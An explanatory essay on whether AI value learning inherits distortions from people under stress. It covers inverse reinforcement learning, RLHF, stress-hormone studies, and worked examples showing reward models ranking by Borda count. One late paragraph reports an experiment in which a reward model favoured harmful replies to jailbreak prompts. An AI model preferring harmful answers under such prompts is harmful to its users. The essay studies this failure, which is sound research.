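# Learning values from people under stress: does a distorted starting point give AI a bad target?

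## What is the argument that stressed people make bad targets for AI?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, instead of following a fixed goal written by a programmer. The approach is attractive because nobody has managed to write down a goal that captures what people want. Sotala notes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values also hampers value learners, because they still need some account of what to look for.

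The people whose choices and ratings AI learns from are often frightened, exhausted, ill or short of money, and many still have habits from hardships that ended years ago. An AI may learn the resulting distortions along with people's wishes, and then pursue both very competently. This is a version of the computing maxim "garbage in, garbage out".

### How a machine learns what people want

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and produces behaviour that earns a high one. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to the goals, expressed as a score, that would best explain it. If a man takes the slow coast road every morning when a motorway would save him ten minutes, the system might infer that he values the view. In its original form, the method relied on the strong assumption that the observed person acts optimally, but the man may be taking the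 coast road just because he is afraid of motorways.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main way developers fit chat assistants to human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a scoring function that stands in for human judgement, to these picks, then train the assistant by trial and error towards answers that score well. Sometimes the preferences come from another language model instead of a person, as IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes in a research brief. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods treat preferences as homogeneous and static. Such methods have no way to record that a rater was tired.

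Extrapolation goes further and works out what a person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or longer thought. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands over box A follows Fred's decision but doesn't give him what he wanted. The essay's larger proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a superintelligence would act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's reference page on the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, also lists faster thought, perfect self-knowledge and better self-control among the improvements. Developers already use the other two methods, but extrapolation of this kind remains a proposal.

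### Mara and her assistant

In a fictional example, Mara lived through two years of food shortage. The shortage is over and she is safe, but she still stockpiles food and gives up visits to her sister to pay for it. An AI household assistant learns her budget priorities from her choices, ranking stored food first and travel near the bottom. It serves those learned priorities well by tracking bulk offers, moving money into the food budget before Mara has thought about it, and no longer suggesting train tickets.

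Whether the assistant has learned a bad target depends on what kind of preference it picked up, and the word "stress" covers different situations that need to be considered separately.

A preference expressed under stress lasts only as long as the stress does. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) gives the example of people who say they want healthy food when they are relaxed but demand greasy food when they are stressed. Mara's purchases would be another example if she had bought in a panic during the shortage and stopped once the shops were full again. The remedy is at least easy to describe, because a person's choices under stress can be compared with the choices they make when calm.

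A preference formed under stress, like Mara's, remains after the hardship ends. The assistant therefore can't wait a week and learn from a calmer Mara with different priorities. It is also hard to say whether her preferences from before or after the shortage should be the standard, since she knew less about shortages before she lived through one.

Some people cannot judge at all, as in delirium or early childhood. A delirious patient who pulls out a drip may have no considered view about drips for anyone to learn, and other people normally decide for such a patient. Yudkowsky thinks that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and he mentions parents and children as a "dangerous" exception that society recognises. Mara is competent and can say why she buys the food, so she is far from that exception. The case for overriding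 a delirious patient does not apply to her, and still less to everyone who slept badly.

### Where the argument comes from

People usually credit George Fuechsel, an early IBM programmer, with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and a syndicated newspaper article about US Army mathematicians brought the idea to a wider public in 1957. The idea goes back at least to Charles Babbage, who designed the first programmable computing device and recalled in 1864 that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give right answers if wrong figures were put into it.

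The maxim applies better to payrolls than to values. A clerk can check a wrong wage against the right one, but nobody has a record of Mara's true priorities to compare with her receipts.

The argument about stressed people doesn't seem to have a standard version, but parts of it appear across writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Davey's article, an interview with the researcher Owain Evans for the Future of Life Institute, comes closest. It goes from the greasy food example to the concern that a system that learns from behaviour could infer the wrong values and cause harm by acting on them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that such systems may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*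 (2025) argues more broadly that aligning AI by observing human preferences may build human biases into it.

The closest recent argument is about societies. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", argue that even coherent and locally respectable preferences often drive societies into dysfunction, and that AI should put accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness before people's preferences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider whether the evolutionary origin of our values might discredit them. In that argument, as in the one about Mara, a suspect history counts against a value, but the history is natural selection instead of the food shortage. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, make a different complaint, that people are in conflict with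 themselves even when they aren't stressed.

### The four premises

Pieced together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Impaired states distort what people prefer. An impaired state is a condition such as fear, pain, exhaustion, intoxication, severe want or mental illness that degrades a person's judgement or self-control.
2. Systems that learn from people copy the distortion.
3. Later reflection or extrapolation does not remove it.
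4. The result is bad by some defensible standard.

Premise 1 would fail if people in impaired states wanted much the same things as at other times, or if the differences were only sensible responses to a changed situation. A starving person who spends all her money on bread, for example, has not lost her judgement. So the evidence has to come from studies that hold the options fixed and vary the person's state.

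In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, people changed their answer to an identical pair around 6 to 20% of the time on average, so a single answer is evidently an unreliable guide to what someone prefers. However, the study did not set out to vary stress, and answers were less stable on pairs with more trade-offs, which looks more like an effect of the difficulty of the choice than of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues also draw a distinction that the premise can use. They hold that alignment should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or wandering attention.

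Premise 2 would fail if the distortion averaged out across many people, or if learners could separate it from the underlying preference. Random errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out, but an error that most raters share remains in the average. Separating the distortion from the preference requires some knowledge of the distortion, just as an audio engineer can remove the hiss from an old tape because she knows what hiss sounds like. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project on aligning AI with moral progress over the centuries, states that nobody can get an unbiased estimate from biased samples without a model of how the samples came about.

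It is unclear how often designers can meet that condition. In Davey's interview, Evans accepts that systems could learn some common, regular patterns. The article's example is a person who resolves at bedtime to get up early and exercise, then stays in bed. Evans is much less hopeful about the rest. Someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead may be showing a bias or may value living for the moment, and the behaviour is the same either way.

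Designers also have to look for the distortion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in theory and practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 alignment papers, most of which don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. This suggests that few people have been checking for the distortion, though it doesn't show that trained systems contain anyone's fear or exhaustion.

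Premise 3 matters only for systems that extrapolate. Mara's assistant repeats what her purchases imply without extrapolating, so the other three premises are enough to make the case against assistants like this. The argument against a proposal like CEV also needs premise 3, and it would fail if people reliably dropped the distorted preference once they knew more, thought longer or calmed down.

Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of this. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people, but in truth he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the extrapolation reduces his hatred, the extrapolated Fred rejects the plan and is horrified by it. Fred's hope is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences, and it gives the extrapolation a reason to remove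 the hatred and leave the rest of him unchanged.

If Mara stores food because she expects another shortage, good information about the supply could change her mind, much as looking inside the boxes would change Fred's. But if she wants full shelves whatever the forecast, and is glad to be someone who keeps them, it is unclear how more knowledge or longer thought would change that. The premise therefore looks weakest for passing states and strongest for lasting preferences that people endorse.

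Premise 4 is a claim about what is good, so an experiment alone could not refute it. It needs a standard that someone can defend without just appealing to their own tastes. Candidates include Mara's later judgement, her well-being, and the effect on other people, including her sister. The premise would fail if the outcome met every standard of that sort, even if it conflicted with the critic's personal tastes.

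Kazeev and Phan give an example in which this premise could hold without the first. They cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was extremely widespread or quite common. Calling a practice common is not the same as wanting it, so the figure is weaker evidence about preferences than they take it to be. In their view, such preferences are rational adaptations to institutions that serve the powerful, and an AI that encoded them would entrench those institutions. If they are right, the outcome is bad even though nobody's judgement has failed. A critic therefore need not show that a person is impaired to show that their preference makes a poor target.

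The standard itself is in dispute. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader writes about people who perpetuate or content themselves with their own oppression and deprivation. An adaptive preference is one that a person has fitted to restricted options, often without noticing, and Khader describes a debate over whether to define its fault as a lack of autonomy or a lack of well-being. Khader favours well-being, because the autonomy diagnosis is especially likely to make outsiders discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Mara's hoarding does not fit the label well, since she is guarding against deprivation rather than accepting it. Her indifference to travel might fit, if she stopped wanting the visits during the years when she could not make them. On a well-being standard, her critics would have to show that she is worse off for missing the visits, and they may not be able to if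 she is content with a full larder and a weekly phone call.

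## Does stress change what people want, and does the change last?

Mara's assistant sees only that she keeps buying rice, and she could be buying it for different reasons. She may expect another shortage. She may think a shortage is unlikely but care more than she used to about never going hungry. Or she may think she has plenty of rice but buy more out of habit.

Stress can alter a choice by changing beliefs, so that danger seems more likely; by changing valuation, so that safety matters more compared with everything else; or by weakening control, so that habit or impulse beats what the person would choose on reflection. Only a change in valuation is a change in what somebody wants. If stress has changed Mara's beliefs, better information could correct them, and if it has weakened her control, she already disagrees with her own shopping. So the premise that impaired states distort people's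 preferences needs evidence that people value things differently under stress, not just that they choose differently.

### Telling the routes apart

There is decent evidence that stress weakens cognitive control. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis of many studies, found that acute stress impairs working memory and cognitive flexibility. These impairments make it harder to keep a plan in mind or drop a routine that no longer fits. *Stress and Decision Making* (Porcelli and Delgado, 2017) describes early research in which stress also biased decisions towards habit. That finding looks less certain, because *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) mentions a recent replication that found no increase in habitual behaviour after acute stress.

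Fear seems to affect people's choices partly by changing their beliefs. Frightened and anxious people tend to judge risks as larger and take fewer of them, although the strength of the link varies a lot between studies.

Beliefs and valuation are harder to separate from each other, because either can lead to the same choice. *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) used a trading game to separate them. In the study, 34 young men took a single 100 mg dose of hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, a hormone the adrenal glands release under stress. Another 41 young men got testosterone gel over two days. Each man also played the game on a placebo. In every round, the players decided how much to invest in each of two stocks and guessed the next price of each, so the researchers could see what the players expected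 as well as what they did.

On average, the men invested 70% more in the riskier stock on cortisol than on placebo, and 46% more on testosterone. Testosterone also made them more optimistic about prices, so they were betting more because they expected to win more. The review *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* points out that cortisol had no such effect on optimism, so it seems to have changed the appetite for risk itself. If that is right, a stress hormone can change what people want, at least for an hour or so. The result doesn't quite fit the usual picture of stress, though, because these men became bolder.

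### Does stress make people cautious?

The best-known experiment on the subject, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues' *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), found the opposite. Cortisol in traders in the City of London had risen by 68% over eight days as the market became more volatile, and the researchers wanted to know whether a rise of that size would by itself affect risk-taking. They gave 36 healthy volunteers, 20 men and 16 women, two eight-day courses of capsules with a break in between. One group took hydrocortisone first and placebo second, another took them in the opposite order, and a third took placebo both times, to check whether people's choices changed with practice. The hydrocortisone raised cortisol in the volunteers' saliva by 69% over the eight days.

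The volunteers chose between pairs of lotteries for real money. In a typical pair, the safe lottery offered a high chance of £30 and a small chance of £90, while the risky one offered a better chance of £90 and some chance of nothing. After eight days on hydrocortisone, people picked safer lotteries. For a coin flip that pays £100 or nothing, their certainty equivalent (the guaranteed sum a person would accept instead of the gamble) fell from £25 on placebo to £14 on hydrocortisone.

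The two figures come from a change in the utility curve, which relates an amount of money to how much a person values it. They match a curve that gives x pounds a value of x^r, where a smaller r means more caution. On placebo, r was 0.50, so £100 had a value of 10. A 50% chance of winning £100 was then worth 5, the same as £25 for certain. After eight days of capsules that raised cortisol, r was 0.35, and the same chance was worth about £14 for certain. According to Kandasamy and colleagues, the drop of 0.15 equals one standard deviation of the variation in risk aversion that earlier studies found between individuals, which is a large change for such a short treatment.

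Beliefs about danger can't easily explain this result, because the screen displayed the odds. However, the men on hydrocortisone gave more weight to small probabilities, and less to large ones, than the women did. Treating a 5% chance as if it were bigger is a mistake about odds, which a person can make without any change in what they want. Still, the main result was a change in how people valued the payouts, and it is probably the cleanest evidence for the valuation route.

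I would not conclude much from 36 people, however, and cortisol is only part of stress. Volunteers who take it in a capsule have no threat to fear. In *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review of drug trials, Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024) note that people often don't experience a change in these hormones as stress.

The other trials of cortisol-type drugs also show no consistent direction of effect. The table lists risk-taking trials from the review and both results from Kandasamy and colleagues. The participant counts include everyone in each trial, including those who took a placebo or a second drug.

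| Drug and dose | Time before the test | People | Effect on risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone, 10 mg | 45 minutes | 104 men | Lower, when people could only gain |
| Hydrocortisone, 20 mg | 45 minutes | 92 men | No significant change |
| Cortisone, 50 mg | 60 minutes | 11 men | No significant change |
| Hydrocortisone, 100 mg (Cueva and colleagues) | 60 minutes | 34 men | Higher |
| Hydrocortisone, 20 mg | 85 minutes | 103 men and women | Higher |
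| Hydrocortisone, first dose fitted to body weight (Kandasamy and colleagues) | 90 minutes | 36 men and women | No significant change |
| Hydrocortisone, 40 mg | 120 minutes | 29 men | Higher |
| Hydrocortisone, repeated doses fitted to body weight (Kandasamy and colleagues) | 8 days | 36 men and women | Lower |

Sarmiento and colleagues think the effect probably depends on timing. Cortisol acts on the brain within minutes, then again through changes in gene activity that typically appear about an hour after the stress begins, so tests at 45 minutes and two hours may measure different processes. The results in the table loosely fit this idea, but the doses also differ by a factor of ten, and people did different tasks, from choosing lotteries to pumping up a cartoon balloon that might burst.

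Experiments that put people under stress avoid the problem of the calm volunteer. The usual method is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech, often as a mock job interview, and then do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, ran a group version with 194 participants, more than in almost any related study. They preregistered the hypothesis that stress would make people more willing to take risks, but found no shift in either direction. The sample gave them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one, but a further analysis found substantial evidence for no change. In an exploratory analysis, women made slightly more cautious choices under stress, but the evidence for a difference between women and men was inconclusive.

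Parslow and Rose also list 16 earlier experiments with similar methods. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk-taking, three found less, and three found both, depending on the person, the gamble or the number of minutes since the stress. Several of the positive results held only for a subgroup, such as participants with high social anxiety. Starcke and Brand suggested in a 2016 meta-analysis that timing, age or gender might explain the disagreement, but Parslow and Rose report that they found no statistically significant evidence for this.

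Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in choosing. Suppose a woman faces ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery, and she truly prefers the safe one in three of them. If stress makes her press the wrong button one time in ten, she will pick the safe lottery 3.4 times on average, because she has seven chances to pick it by mistake and only three to pick the risky one by mistake. She looks more cautious, but her preferences haven't changed. Someone who truly prefers the safe lottery in seven of the ten choices would pick it 6.6 times on average and look bolder. Only two of the 16 earlier studies acknowledged this problem, so their results could mix changed preferences with more frequent mistakes.

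### Does stress make people impatient?

Patience is the other preference that researchers have tested often. They offer people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and vary the amounts until the person has no preference between the two. A common formula for the results is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k measures impatience. The idea that k goes up under stress is popular, since it would explain why people under pressure borrow at terrible rates or start smoking again.

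Riis-Vestergaard, van Ast and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of hydrocortisone administration on intertemporal choice*, tested whether hydrocortisone changes how 78 healthy men choose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. One group took 10 mg of the drug 15 minutes before choosing, another took it 195 minutes before, and a third took only placebo. The later payment was always €20, and the sooner one started at €10 and moved up or down with each man's answers. The 15-minute group had a much stronger preference for the sooner payment, but the 195-minute group showed no such effect. One weakness is that the researchers chose not to measure patience before giving the drug. Another is that the 15-minute group already differed from the placebo group in negative mood on arrival, which the researchers had to adjust for afterwards.

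Studies that stress people directly don't back this up. *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* reports no difference between stressed and unstressed participants at any of six combinations of delays. Forbes and colleagues pooled 14 effects from 11 experiments, all with a stress test and a comparison group, and found an average difference of −0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20). The true effect could therefore be moderate in one direction, small in the other, or zero. The result didn't depend on whether the stress was physical or social, or whether the money was real. An earlier meta-analysis from 2014 found a moderate-to-large effect, but it included surveys that asked people how stressed they were. In those surveys, impatience may have caused the stress, or debt may have caused both.

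*Stress may increase choice of sooner outcomes, but not temporal discounting* (Haushofer, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleverer test, with 578 people from informal settlements in Nairobi. Some went through the Trier test or a calm version of it, and others took 20 mg of hydrocortisone or a placebo. The researchers asked about losses and tedious tasks as well as gains, because an impatient person should put bad things off. If the future counts for less, a larger loss next month can hurt less than a smaller one today, so someone whose k has gone up should choose the larger, later loss more often.

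The stressed participants did the reverse, choosing the smaller, sooner outcome more often in all three cases, by between 3% and 9%. They took money early, but they also took losses and did chores early. People who had stopped caring about the future would probably have put off the losses and chores. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that stress may instead make any future outcome, good or bad, less attractive, as if waiting itself had become unpleasant. They call the result tentative because it loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarity among observations from the same cluster. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning for anyone who infers what people want from their choices, because the stressed participants would have looked impatient if it had tested only gains.

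### When the pain is close

Experimenters keep laboratory stress mild for ethical reasons, so changes in what people want might be clearer during something as intense as childbirth. Women sometimes plan for months to give birth without anaesthesia and then ask for it in labour, which looks like a textbook case of a preference expressed under stress.

*Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) applied the mathematics of delay discounting to women's decisions during childbirth. This is a natural application because, under the formula for patience, people can reverse a choice as a reward gets closer. A person with k = 0.5 per month who is offered €20 now or €40 in three months values the €40 at 40 / 2.5 = €16 today, so she takes the €20. If both payments are six months further away, the €20 is worth 20 / 4 = €5 to her today and the €40 is worth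 40 / 5.5, or about €7.30, so she prefers to wait for the €40. Her choice reverses when the €20 becomes immediate, even though her k and utility curve stay the same.

A woman in labour may be in a similar position. Two months before the birth, an hour of pain relief and the birth she has planned are both distant, and the birth matters more to her. In the delivery room, relief is minutes away, so she may want it more. On this account, her pattern of wants has stayed the same, and it can't be divided into a distorted set to discard and an undistorted set to keep. Severe pain may also change her valuation directly, and we can't tell from a switch in her request which of these happened.

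What people want also depends on what they believe, and a person in distress may be better informed than she was when calm. A woman who has never given birth has to guess how painful labour will be when she writes her birth plan, but by the sixth hour of labour she knows. If she changes her mind because it hurts more than she expected, her earlier, calmer wish was the mistaken one.

Women's views after giving birth are of limited help. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) compared 23 women who planned a natural birth and had one with 24 who planned one but then asked for an epidural. The epidural group reported significantly less pain, but 88% of them were less satisfied with the birth than the women who gave birth without one.

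The study did not assign women to epidurals at random, so it can't show that the birth plan was the real preference and the request a distortion. Its surveys suggest that longer labour, more pain than expected, worry about the baby and a sense of having failed may all have affected how the women felt afterwards. A woman can be disappointed that she needed an epidural and still be very glad she had it. A questionnaire can't show whether she would have been happier after the same long labour without pain relief.

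### Once the stress is over

These studies are mostly about preferences expressed under stress, and any changes they find seem to fade. In the hydrocortisone trial, the impatience was present at 15 minutes but absent at 195. Waiting until a person has calmed down therefore looks like a reasonable remedy for this kind of change, although, as with childbirth, the calm person may know less than the person under stress.

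The trading experiment hints that cortisol's effect did not simply reverse when the men stopped taking it. Men who took cortisol in the first week and placebo in the second reduced their risky investments by 13% on average, while men who took placebo first increased theirs by 177%. If the effect had ended with the drug, the first group's risky investments should have fallen by about 64%, the reverse of a 177% rise. Cueva and colleagues consider both learning between the weeks and a lingering drug effect possible, and with groups this small the gap could also be chance.

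Mara's preference formed under stress, and the experiments are much less useful for understanding cases like hers. Researchers can't starve volunteers for two years, and the longest experiments here lasted about a week. In Nairobi, participants underwent the same stressful procedure, or took the same pill, on seven consecutive days. The effect on their choices was about the same on the seventh day as on the first. However, only 76% of the people in the stressful version of the Trier test were still taking part by the seventh day, compared with 91% in the calm version, so the people who minded the stress most may have dropped out. Haushofer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot imitate stress that lasts for years. Sarmiento and colleagues similarly note that long-term stress gradually wears on the body in a way that a single dose of a drug doesn't.

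Cushing's syndrome provides some evidence about longer exposure. The body is exposed to too much cortisol for a long time, and patients often have trouble with memory, attention and planning. According to the same review, these problems persist even after treatment, possibly because of changes in the structure of the brain. This is a serious and lasting effect on control, but it doesn't follow that former patients want different things. Forbes and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.14 between symptoms of post-traumatic stress and impatience, which means that the symptoms account for about 2% of the variation in impatience between people. Even that 2% may not be an effect of trauma, since a correlation doesn't show which came first.

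The evidence closest to Mara's situation comes from people who have lived through disasters. Haushofer and colleagues cite four studies, including Voors and colleagues (2012), that found greater impatience after shocks such as conflicts and natural disasters, and they think stress may be part of the explanation. These studies matter a great deal to the argument about AI because they examine real hardship and the choices people made after it, but they are also the hardest to interpret.

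Suppose a flood destroys a man's house, and a year later a researcher offers him €10 tomorrow or €20 in three months. He takes the €10. He may have become more impatient. He may also need roof tiles this week, in which case his budget has changed but his tastes haven't. Or he may have come to believe, possibly correctly, that promises about three months from now are often broken where he lives. Even in a university laboratory, Riis-Vestergaard and colleagues asked participants whether they had believed the money would arrive on the promised date, and whether they had debts. These questions matter much more after a flood.

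With long-term poverty, it stays hard to tell whether people's values have changed or only their circumstances for as long as the poverty lasts. A poor person who takes a small sum now over a larger one next month may be impatient, or may have rent due on Friday. To detect a change in what people value, a study would have to compare people with similar savings and expectations who differ only in what they have been through. Ideally, it would also have measured their preferences beforehand.

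So it is plausible that hardship changes people's preferences in lasting ways, and that someone like Mara could exist. But the evidence for lasting change is weaker than the evidence that stress affects people while they are under it, and a lasting change would not necessarily be damage.

### Is there one distortion?

The results on selfishness, like those on risk and patience, cast doubt on the idea that stress pushes everyone the same way. The garbage-in argument would be easier to make if stress made everyone, for instance, more cautious, impatient and selfish, because developers would then know what to look for. Margittai (2018) reports a drug trial with 150 men in which hydrocortisone made them more generous towards people they were close to. The effect disappeared when the men also took a drug that activated noradrenaline, another chemical the body releases under stress. Lüpken, Schnitzler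 and Kalenscher (2025) describe a wider pattern in which studies link cortisol to friendly and helpful behaviour and noradrenaline to antagonistic behaviour. Stress raises both, so whether a stressed person becomes kinder or nastier may depend on the balance between them and on who she is with.

Stress may also affect men and women differently. Before giving anyone hormones, Cueva and colleagues measured natural cortisol in 142 people who traded in a laboratory market. Men with higher levels traded more. Women with higher levels traded less, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Another experiment that Parslow and Rose list found that stress made men more willing to speculate and women less willing. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* warns that nearly all of the hormone results come from men and that there is no reason to assume they apply to women.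 A system that used this research to apply the same stress correction to everyone could easily adjust half of its users' choices in the wrong direction.

The evidence supports the premise, but in a weaker form than the argument needs. The best-supported effects are on thinking and self-control, along with the tendency of frightened people to see more danger and avoid it. These can distort a choice without changing what the person values. The one large effect on valuation, the fall from £25 to £14, comes from a small experiment that used a hormone instead of a frightening event. But a larger experiment with real stress found no change in risk preferences, and a meta-analysis found none in patience. On this evidence, a tired or frightened person's choices are a less reliable guide to her wishes than usual, but it is much less clear that her wishes have changed.

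## What does a learning system infer from choices made under stress?

If stress often makes choices less reliable and only sometimes changes what people want, it would help if learning systems handled the two cases differently. Most can't, because they usually assume the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones.

### From choices to values

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the model to interpret many kinds of behaviour, from comparing two options to switching off a robot. In its simplest form, it gives the probability that a person chooses option c:

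P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every available option c′)

Here r(c) is the option's value to the person, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high β almost always picks the best option.

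Suppose Mara has enough spare money each week for either a visit to her sister or another batch of stored food. For this example, we can stipulate her true values. The visit is worth 2 to her, the food is worth 1, and her sensitivity is 1. With only two options, the formula depends on the visit's advantage, d, which is its value minus the value of the food:

P(visit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

With d = 1, a calm Mara chooses the visit in 73% of weeks.

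A learner works backwards from the 73%. It looks for the advantage that makes her record of choices most likely, which is

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

where p is the share of weeks in which she chose the visit and ln is the natural logarithm. If the learner assumes the right β, it gets back to an advantage of 1. Reward models for chat assistants usually rely on the same formula, under the name Bradley–Terry, with two replies in place of the visit and the food.

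### Noise and shifted values

Suppose first that Mara is afraid in half of the weeks, and that fear only makes her choose as if by coin toss. She then makes the visit in 62% of weeks, and the inferred advantage of visiting falls from 1 to about 0.47. The learner underestimates how much she wants to see her sister, but it still ranks the visit first, so an assistant that always buys the higher-ranked option would behave as before.

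Now suppose that fear raises the value of stored food from 1 to 4. In fearful weeks, the visit has an advantage of −2 and she chooses it only 12% of the time. Across all weeks she chooses it 43% of the time, so the learner infers an advantage of about −0.30 and ranks food first. It would do so whenever more than about 38% of weeks were fearful.

The Boltzmann model can't represent this second kind of fear. A lower β can represent more random choices, but it can't make the worse option more likely to be chosen than the better one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that noise can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

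The assistant then makes things worse by acting on the ranking consistently. On her own, Mara would still make about 22 visits a year, most of them in calm weeks. An assistant that always picks the higher-ranked option would never choose a visit. By her calm values, a year of her own choices is worth about 74 and a year of the assistant's is worth 52, so she is better off choosing for herself, even when her choices are frightened and inconsistent. The fifty-second batch of rice would probably be worth less to her than the first, which would change the gap.

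More data of the same kind doesn't help. If each week has an even chance of being fearful, there is about a 5% chance that Mara chooses the visit in most of the first 100 weeks, in which case the learner gets the ranking right by luck. After 1,000 weeks that chance is almost zero, and the learner is very confident that the advantage is close to −0.30.

Finally, suppose the fear is permanent. Mara chooses the visit in 12% of weeks, the learner infers an advantage of −2, and the model fits her choices perfectly. A woman who had never known a shortage and simply loved a full larder would make the same choices. If Mara's fear came in spells of a few weeks, her visits would cluster in the calm periods, and somebody might notice. Permanent fear leaves no such pattern to reveal the error. We can call −2 a mistake only because the example stipulated a value of 1 for food, which no longer shows in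 her behaviour.

### When the rater's state is missing from the data

Chat assistants learn from many raters, and the data don't normally record who was tired or frightened. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a person's feedback but that the learner never receives. Their examples include the rater's identity and various kinds of irrationality. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds situational factors, which would cover a rater's fear.

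When there is hidden context, standard reward-model training provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. In this setting, an option's score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of how a household should spend some spare money: visit relatives, stock up on food, or buy water barrels. In 60% of comparisons the rater is calm and ranks the visit first, food second and barrels third. In the other 40% the rater is frightened and ranks food first, barrels second and the visit third. The proportions come from an example about favourite colours in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

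| Answer | Wins against visit | Wins against food | Wins against barrels | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Food | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Barrels | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters rank the visit first, so it beats each of the other answers head to head, but the reward model gives food the highest score.

This happens because training fits the scores so that each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so an answer with a higher observed total needs a higher score. The scores therefore end up in the same order as the totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for food, 0 for the visit and −1.24 for barrels. They predict that food beats the visit 58% of the time and beats barrels 82% of the time, while the observed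 rates are 40% and 100%. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to 140%, as the observed rates do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the result. The proof is for an idealised learner that has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise to answers nobody has rated, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

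The rule can let a frightened minority decide which answer comes first. If raters compared only the visit and food, food would win only if frightened raters made more than half of the comparisons. With the barrels included, just over a third is enough, because calm and frightened raters both prefer food to the barrels. Near-duplicate answers lower the threshold further, and Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's candidate answers often include many rewordings of the same answer. With eight versions of the barrels answer, food would come first once frightened raters made just over 10% of the comparisons.

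Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The visit would then come first, and the frightened ratings would have no effect. But if frightened people gave 51% of the ratings, the vote would discard the calm ones instead.

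Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. This resembles the case where fear only made Mara's choices more random. The result doesn't apply to fear that favours food over visits, because that fear doesn't affect every option in the same way.

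When the condition fails, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the average. Suppose the calm half of the raters value one answer 3 points above another, while the frightened half value it 1 point below. On average, they value the first answer 1 point higher. In a second population, the calm half value the first answer 1 point higher and the frightened half value it 3 points lower, so on average they value it 1 point lower. If every rater picks the answer they value more, both populations split evenly, and a learner given only the picks can't tell them apart.

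Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how hidden context affects reward models built from a language model. Some of their labels marked the more helpful reply and others marked the less harmful one, but the reward model was not told which labels were which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Because the researchers had another language model relabel half of the data to make the purpose of each label harder to guess, the experiment shows that hidden context can do damage, but not how much it does in ordinary training. It also did not involve raters under stress.

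### How accurate does the model of a person need to be?

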